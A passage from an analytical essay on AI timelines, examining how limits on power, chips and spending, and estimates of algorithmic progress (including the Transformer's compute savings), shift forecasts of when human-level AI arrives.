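Electricity supply hasn't slowed the growth of the largest sites so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, their power needs had doubled every year, which would bring the largest to 9 gigawatts by 2030. Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year). Epoch AI also finds that the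 record for computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). Computing power has grown faster than power capacity because chips now do more with each watt.

Chip supply affects every laboratory, but factories can increase output quickly when customers want a particular product. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. Part of this increase came from more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

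The fast memory that supplies each processor with data grew from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. If memory makers can't expand as fast as processor makers, buyers will bid up the price of memory, and the same budget will buy fewer complete chips.

It isn't clear how tight the supply still is. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But late in the year, a headline on The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If these reflect more than a pause between chip generations, customers' willingness to pay may limit growth before factory capacity does.

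### A share of the economy

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates the most a government might spend on a single AI experiment. It bases the estimate on the Manhattan Project, whose peak cost it puts at about 1% of American GDP. The Apollo programme reached about 0.5%. One percent of GDP in 2018 was $200 billion, the sum used in the worked example here.

The 1% figure for the Manhattan Project overstates its annual cost, because a study that Carey quotes divides three years of spending by one year's GDP. The average was closer to a third of a percent a year. But America spent about 4.5% of GDP a year on nuclear weapons for several years afterwards, so a government that thought its survival depended on AI could spend well over 1%.

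The economy has also grown. One percent of American GDP is now about $330 billion, so a $200 billion training run would take 0.6%, slightly more than Apollo did at its peak. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centres and equipment had already reached 0.8% of American GDP in early 2026. Private companies are making most of this investment and expect to earn it back, so it is easier than a government programme to expand while profits rise and to cut when they fall.

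Worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If investment grows 70% a year while world output stays flat, it will reach 10% of output in about four and a half years. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will get there in less than three years. 10% is not a hard limit, but spending at that level would compete with housing, transport and ordinary industry for workers and materials.

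### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to pause training. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards.

The effect of a pause on the arrival date depends on what stops. If a company stops training but keeps receiving chips and improving its methods, it can start a larger run when the pause ends and return to its original schedule. The pause then delays human-level AI only if the run that would have produced it was due to take place during the pause. If purchases and research stop too, the whole schedule moves back by the length of the pause. At G = 10, two weeks of growth increases effective compute by about 9%, far less than the uncertainty in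 any estimate of the compute required. Competitors may also keep going, in which case the company loses its lead but the date doesn't move much.

An agreement among all the leading developers to increase compute more slowly would matter much more, because its effect would grow every year it stayed in force.

### From slower compute to slower progress

All these limits reduce the growth of compute. If laboratories also need compute to discover better algorithms, a shortage slows progress twice. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this effect. It predicts METR's time horizon from two equations:

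**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and E is the compute used for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. (These letters have different meanings in the Chinchilla formula.) In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which increases with experiment compute by an amount that depends on λ. The parameter β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

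The derivation uses logarithmic growth rates, so the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its two factors.

1. Effective compute grows at the rate of training compute plus the rate of algorithmic progress.
2. Suppose 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. The horizon then grows γ times as fast as effective compute.
3. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow quickly, the rate rises until harder ideas cancel the extra effort. It settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
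4. If laboratories divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow at the same rate, g. The time horizon therefore grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
5. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That is possible in this model only if γ was constant too.

If γ stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues use 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the time horizon's growth rate about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, both growth rates halve, and the horizon takes almost fourteen months to double.

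The general formula gives a milder answer because it treats algorithmic progress as a separate factor. Using the rates from Genewein and colleagues, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute reduces the growth of effective compute from 11.25-fold to 5.8-fold a year if algorithmic progress is unaffected, or to 3.4-fold if algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

The second equation leaves out researchers, which seems extreme. Whitfill and colleagues also tried including them, assuming OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year after compute growth slows. Halving compute growth then reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The estimate depends on how well people can replace experiments, which is hard to measure, but ordinary hiring offsets little of the slowdown.

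### Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that if developers change only the training compute, and not the algorithms, a plot of time horizon against compute will be a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models that each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way.

They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave 30 data points in total. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted lines with one shared slope, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

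The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little text for their number of parameters. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

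The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the corrected points still bend slightly downwards, and a curve fits them better, with an R² of 0.972. If the bend is real, each further increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less than the last one did. The test supports the link between compute and time horizon. Even a good fit can't confirm the second equation, which links experiments to algorithmic progress, because algorithms hardly vary within each family, so that link remains an assumption.

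### Four years for a one-month task

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plan to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. They assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the pace planned for 2029–2030. In this scenario, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

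On the old trend, AI would complete tasks that take people a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years, because AI reaches that reliability later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth has slowed. For tasks that take people a week, at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years because the milestone is closer. If Whitfill and colleagues use the curve instead of the straight line, that delay also becomes seven years.

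The seven-year figures are hard to trust. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative, and later events have weakened it in two ways.

First, the derivation depends on time horizons and compute having grown steadily, but recent horizons have doubled about every three and a half months. The growth rate of compute hasn't doubled to match, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, horizons would reach a month of work, or about 167 hours, in spring 2028 if they doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if they doubled every three and a half. Either way, AI would reach the milestone at 50% reliability by about the time the planned slowdown begins, so most of the four-year delay would disappear. The delay may last longer at 80% reliability, because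 those horizons are much shorter.

OpenAI has also raised its planned spending on compute. In February 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a total of $600 billion through 2030. By July the total had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation to investors from the same month.

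A larger total doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose each total covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the $50 billion planned for 2026. Spending $600 billion then requires growth of about 45% a year, and spending $856 billion requires about 64%, whereas OpenAI's spending has recently tripled each year. With hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, compute growth on a logarithmic scale would fall to 52% of its recent rate under the smaller plan and 60% under the larger one.

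The contracts OpenAI has signed so far imply even slower growth. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that annual spending under OpenAI's disclosed contracts will peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to a Chinese news report, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That is growth of 30% a year from $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI will presumably sign more contracts, but it hasn't yet committed to spending growth anywhere near the current trend.

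The model's largest omission is AI that does research itself. Its second equation leaves out the possibility that such AI could get more out of each experiment, so it assumes there is no feedback loop in which better AI speeds up its own development. Whitfill and colleagues say their results hold only until such a loop begins. Their forecast is best read as applying only while compute remains the bottleneck.

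### Losing money once, or growing more slowly

A company that loses half its budget and then resumes its old growth rate is in a much better position than one whose budget stops growing. The next table uses the first worked example, with a run of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and effective compute growing tenfold a year. In each scenario, something changes in mid-2028.

| Required compute (FLOP, 2025 algorithms) | No change | Budget halves once, then grows as before | Budget stays flat, algorithms unaffected | Budget stays flat, algorithms slow too |
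|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | late 2028 | early 2029 | end of 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 1e33 | late 2031 | early 2032 | mid-2033 | late 2038 |
| 1e36 | late 2034 | early 2035 | early 2038 | early 2048 |

With a flat budget, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 2.1-fold a year (last column).

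Halving the budget delays the date by less than four months in every row, which is consistent with the rule for one-off changes. The delay is about six months if a smaller budget also means fewer experiments. Freezing the budget hardly changes the date in the first row, where the developer has almost reached the requirement by mid-2028, but it adds between three and thirteen years in the last row. A forecaster who expects human-level AI to need 1e30 FLOP can therefore mostly ignore the limits on spending, while one who expects 1e36 has to predict decades of worldwide investment in computing.

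By the same rule, once growth has slowed to 2.1-fold a year, multiplying the budget by ten brings the date forward by about three years instead of one, even if none of the extra money goes into experiments. But to keep the second row's original date of late 2031, the developer would have to raise its frozen budget more than tenfold in mid-2028. It would have to pay at once for chips that it would otherwise have bought over the next three years at falling prices.

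## How quickly algorithms reduce the compute required

Most of the calculations so far assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. This assumption matters most when budgets stop growing, because most of the remaining progress then has to come from algorithms. The rate is also one of the least certain numbers in the formula. Estimates range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year, largely because researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for several different things.

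### Two models with the same score

The simplest method is to find two equally capable models from different years and compare the compute that went into them:

**yearly rate = (compute of the older model / compute of the newer model)^(1 / years between them)**

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fell. They trained newer networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the network's top five predictions for 79.1% of the test photos. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed a 44th of AlexNet's training compute. Over those seven years, the compute required fell about 1.7-fold a year, halving roughly every 16 months.

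EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photos than AlexNet, and each pass took half the arithmetic. How much each of these two changes affected the total compute varied a lot between networks. GoogleNet, an earlier improvement on AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took 2.6 times as much arithmetic.

The measured gain depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. The model had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. The yearly rate hardly changes because the gain is spread over seven years.

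Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute of models that perform equally well can give absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute required fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Models from a single company also differ widely in efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared models from the same developers, allowing for release date, and found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of its compute than one at the 10th. The choice of models can therefore affect an estimate of progress more than a year or two of actual progress does, so most researchers fit a trend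 through many models.

### Fitting a trend

The threefold figure comes mainly from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older standard collection called Penn Treebank. They then extended the Chinchilla scaling law so that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

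**N_eff = N × e^(a × years)**

**D_eff = D × e^(b × years)**

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, and the fit determines a and b. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if algorithms double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute grows 2 × 4 = 8-fold in 24 months. This is three doublings, or one every eight months.

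In the fitted model, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or grows 2.7-fold per year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model. Across the ten that best predicted held-out data, the median doubling time was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval was wider, from 1.5 to 17.6. They found no strong evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down, although they could easily have missed a modest change with the data they had.

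The same approach gives a similar answer for image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the improvement in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its estimate that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5-fold reduction each year, noticeably faster than the AlexNet comparison suggests.

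Steady gains of this kind also occur outside AI. Hernandez and Brown describe a test of software for mixed-integer programming, which solves planning problems such as scheduling. On fixed hardware, the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such software ran the test, so he had a reason to make progress look fast. Still, the result suggests that algorithms can keep improving for decades.

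A basic weakness of the statistical method is that it counts any improvement in models that doesn't come from more compute as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to the way economists measure productivity, as whatever growth is left over after they account for the inputs.

It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms, so the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if smaller laboratories have better algorithms. Parker Whitfill, co-author of the forecast of a compute slowdown, argued that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating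 rebuttal" in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI.

Another bias comes from the growing size of training runs. Suppose a method invented in 2018 cut the compute required tenfold at the time, and cuts it a hundredfold on the larger runs of 2025. Even if nobody invents anything else, the fit will show a tenfold gain over seven years, or 1.4-fold a year. The researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example like this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point, that if researchers compare every new model with a very old algorithm, one large advance can look like a steady series of small ones.

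This bias matters less if training runs keep growing, because the extra gains will continue. If training runs stop growing, the historical rate overstates future gains.

### Putting newer models on one scale

Wikipedia text is a poor test of recent systems, since companies seldom publish such scores and train their models to do much more than predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related each model's capability to its training compute like this:

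**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

Here k is the gain from additional compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated from families of Llama models whose members differ in size but share the same training recipe, and it averaged 0.168. The calculated value of b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so algorithms improved about sixfold a year.

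The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four in each of three Llama families. Llama and Llama 2 imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less than the earlier ones, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Including the statistical uncertainty for each family widens the range to between no progress and 50-fold a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the December 2025 estimate would be quite close to the one from 2024.

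Mertens and colleagues got a result between the two from a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and estimated the effects of compute, release date and developer separately. From the earliest group of models to the latest, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The groups are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is a factor of between three and four per year.

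### Catching up with the best models

The same 809 models show why some estimates are so much higher. Between the first and last groups, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Meanwhile, the least compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

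The fall in the compute needed to reach that modest score is an example of catch-up progress, which measures how quickly an ability takes less compute to reproduce after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms make to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires comparisons with training runs that never happened. Nobody spent billions of dollars training a neural network in 2012, so researchers have to use scaling laws to estimate how well one would have performed.

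The highest estimate of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach it. He then fitted a line to estimate how fast that amount fell. At the median level, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 each year. An average across levels, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave a factor of about 60.

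He checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run despite being smaller, so part of the reduction in training compute comes from using more compute for inference.

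The rates for individual score levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, but methods hadn't improved that much in that time. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that models like Grok 3 used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which makes the later savings look larger. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The median is the better summary because it stayed at 16 times a year, while the weighted average fell to 44.

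Shah also pointed out that developers may train newer models with these benchmarks in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is. Even so, their predictions ended up close. For one of the higher score levels, Scher predicted that the compute required would fall 20-fold over the following year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

Catch-up is fast partly because developers who are behind can train small models to imitate the leader's, a technique called distillation. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first so that DistilBERT could imitate it.

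Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models, because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. That is right for estimating how soon a second company, or a hostile government, could copy a given ability. But the first developer of human-level AI will have no human-level model to imitate. Applying the 16-fold rate to that first system would give a date that is much too early.

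### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

Prices also fall because of competition and cheaper hardware. To allow for competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more exact figure of 3.22 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science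 questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

That paper treats the similarity to the 2024 training estimate as evidence that the two methods agree. Byrnes thinks the similar results have different explanations, and argues that prices fell mainly because companies distilled ever better large models into small, cheap ones. His doubts seem justified, because the price of using AI could fall while the cost of training it rose. A small model can match a larger one if it trains on much more data, and a tenfold saving in inference may take ten to a hundred times the training compute.

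Price estimates are more useful for predicting how soon a human-level system would become cheap enough for wide use, but the rate of decline varies widely around the average. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### How much of the progress is algorithms

Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories:

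- improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as network designs and training rules
- methods that let models handle longer texts
- engineering that makes better use of particular chips
- better training data, including text from human experts and from other models
- changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as reasoning or processing images.

Byrnes estimates that the learning algorithm's efficiency has grown less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. He says he is not an expert on the subject and wrote quickly, so his numbers are rough.

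His example of GPT-2 shows how much the definition matters. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
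| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Better learning algorithms alone raise efficiency by a factor of less than 1.3 a year. Including better data raises the factor to 1.7, and also including better use of the chips raises it to 1.9. All three figures are for the same two models.

Hans Gundlach later measured progress with model size and data held constant. He used the records of a public contest in which entrants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. The compute required fell about 1.6-fold a year. This is consistent with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The paper attributes most of the additional gain in large runs to the transformer and the Chinchilla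 correction. The contest is a limited measure of progress because some winning tricks work only on small models and entrants could not look for better data.

Ho's review argues that better data probably accounts for most of the recent progress, because developers have moved from unfiltered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by contrast, estimates the gain from data at threefold or less, but describes this estimate as highly uncertain.

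Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers test. Data chosen to teach mathematics should raise mathematics scores much more than it improves prediction of Wikipedia articles. This could help explain why estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on prediction error.

A saving in compute has the same effect on the arrival date whether it comes from a better method or better training text, but its source affects whether the trend can continue. Improving the data requires spending on experts and practice problems, and a forecast that counts only the cost of chips omits that spending.

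Post-training is another reason the estimates differ. The 2024 estimate excluded it, and later ones include some of its benefits but little of the compute it uses, because companies rarely publish that figure. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Estimates that cover 2023 to 2025 include this jump, but similar jumps may not happen every two years.

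With post-training included, Ho's best guess for overall progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he says his answer might vary from day to day. He also finds the implications of such a high rate hard to believe. Tenfold progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though their designs are not that different. Another comparison in the review suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

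Forecasters can easily count better use of chips twice, once as added compute and again as algorithmic progress. For example, connecting more chips might lower a company's utilization from 60% to 40%, and its engineers might then restore it to 60%. The engineers could reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who counts the FLOP that the chips actually perform has already included it. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some hardware gains.

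### What the disagreement does to the date

The next table shows how long it takes to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. In the middle column, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.75-fold that Genewein and colleagues get by combining growth in spending and hardware. In the last column, the budget stays flat and hardware improves 1.5-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years if compute grows 3.6-fold | Years if the budget stays flat |
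|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (fixed data and model size) | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 3-fold (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold (combined benchmarks) | 3.0 | 4.2 |

As long as budgets keep growing, assuming that algorithms reduce the compute required 6-fold a year rather than 1.6-fold brings the date forward by a little over two years. The statistical uncertainty in a single study can matter more. The December 2025 estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, which corresponds to a wait of 7.2 years at the low end and 1.8 years at the high end.

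A forecaster estimating when the first human-level system will arrive should use a frontier rate that includes better data and post-training. Three- to sixfold a year seems reasonable and is close to the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ho's tenfold guess would shorten the wait to 2.6 years, but the direct evidence for it is weak. The threefold rate in the earlier examples is at the cautious end because the study behind it excluded post-training.

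Catch-up rates measure how quickly algorithms reduce the compute needed to copy an existing ability. If that compute falls 16-fold a year, a laboratory with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's model in about 20 months, even without buying more chips. This matters a great deal to a government trying to control who has dangerous AI, but it doesn't make the first such system arrive any sooner.

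The 1.6-fold rate is more relevant to laboratories whose training runs stay small. The three- and sixfold rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and some of that progress may have depended on the growth. If the budget stays flat, the wait in the last column of the table could be closer to ten years than to four or six.

The rate matters even more for forecasts that start from Cotra's anchors, because it also determines how much compute a 2025 training run would have needed with 2020 algorithms. A run of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 is equivalent to about 5e27 FLOP if algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year, and to about 4e30 if they improved sixfold. The short-horizon anchor of 1e31 FLOP is about 1,900 times the first figure and less than three times the second. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms continue to improve at their past rate, training runs would reach the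 anchor 4.3 years after mid-2025 at the lower rate and about four months after at the higher one.

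## What a single algorithmic breakthrough would change

A yearly rate spreads progress evenly, but a laboratory could also find one method that cuts the required compute tenfold or more at once. By the rule for one-off changes, a k-fold cut brings the date forward by log(k) / log(G) years. The table applies this rule at three growth rates from the earlier examples.

| Cut in required compute | Years gained if budgets keep rising (G = 10) | Years gained if the budget is frozen (G = 4.5) | Years gained if the budget is frozen and algorithms slow too (G = 2.1) |
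|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.0 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

A breakthrough can't save more years than are left to wait. Suppose the requirement is 1e30 FLOP and the largest run in mid-2025 is the usual 5e26. If effective size grows tenfold a year (G = 10), the largest run reaches 5e28 by mid-2027. That is still 20 times too small, a gap that takes another 1.3 years to close. Cutting the requirement tenfold then would save one year. Cutting it a hundredfold or a thousandfold would save 1.3 years, because either cut brings the requirement below the size of existing runs.

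In that situation, human-level AI arrives a few months after somebody makes the discovery, because the model still has to be trained. A bigger training budget doesn't make it arrive sooner. The extra size of the thousandfold cut matters because it would let a company with a fiftieth of the leader's compute train the system too.

### What the Transformer saved

The best experimental evidence on whether such cuts happen is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025. They first tested small improvements using ablations. In each one, they replaced one component of a modern Transformer with an older component and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

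Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each unit in the network applies to its input) reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The two biggest reductions, a factor of 1.87 each, came from a better rule for adjusting the parameters and from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

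The savings also overlapped. If four of the changes had worked independently, they would have saved 3.4-fold together, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.3-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the savings from separate ablations therefore exaggerates the total. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a larger combined saving, 3.5-fold from three improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2, but both results are far below a hundredfold.

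The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was much bigger. An LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, and fitted a curve to each:

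**Transformer: remaining error ∝ C^−0.093**

**LSTM: remaining error ∝ C^−0.067**

The Transformer's compute advantage grows with the size of the run, even though the exponents are similar. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

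In runs of 1e15 FLOP, the Transformer and all the other changes tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of about eight. Switching from LSTMs to the Transformer reduced it roughly 77-fold on its own with the amount of compute typical of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and 352-fold with the amount typical of 2023.

The Chinchilla correction was the other change whose value depended on scale. Before it, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters instead of text. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, without running experiments, to calculate how much compute the correction saved. The savings were only about 1.2-fold for a training run of 1e20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels, and about 60-fold for a run of 2e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's.

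All the savings between 2012 and 2023 multiply to 3,360-fold, and the Transformer accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale.

The larger figures are extrapolations. In the Epoch AI review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP. The revised paper defines "2023 compute" as 1.3e22 FLOP, so the curve has to hold over five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than its curve predicts.

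The 77-fold figure needs a shorter extrapolation and is easier to believe. If it is about right, one advance between 2012 and 2023 approached a hundredfold saving when it arrived, and none reached a thousandfold. Most discoveries save far less. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies frequently find savings of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and very occasionally 10-fold.

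### Why a breakthrough can still need a large budget

A method like the Transformer is most useful to whoever can afford the largest runs. Suppose a new design improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, with a compute saving that is proportional to C^0.39 and reaches 1,000-fold in a run of 1e27 FLOP. The next table shows the saving in smaller runs. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, as before.

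| Training run (FLOP) | Rental cost | Saving from the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | $14 | none (slightly worse than a Transformer) |
| 1e21 | $1,400 | 5-fold |
| 1e24 | $1.4 million | 70-fold |
| 1e27 | $1.4 billion | 1,000-fold |

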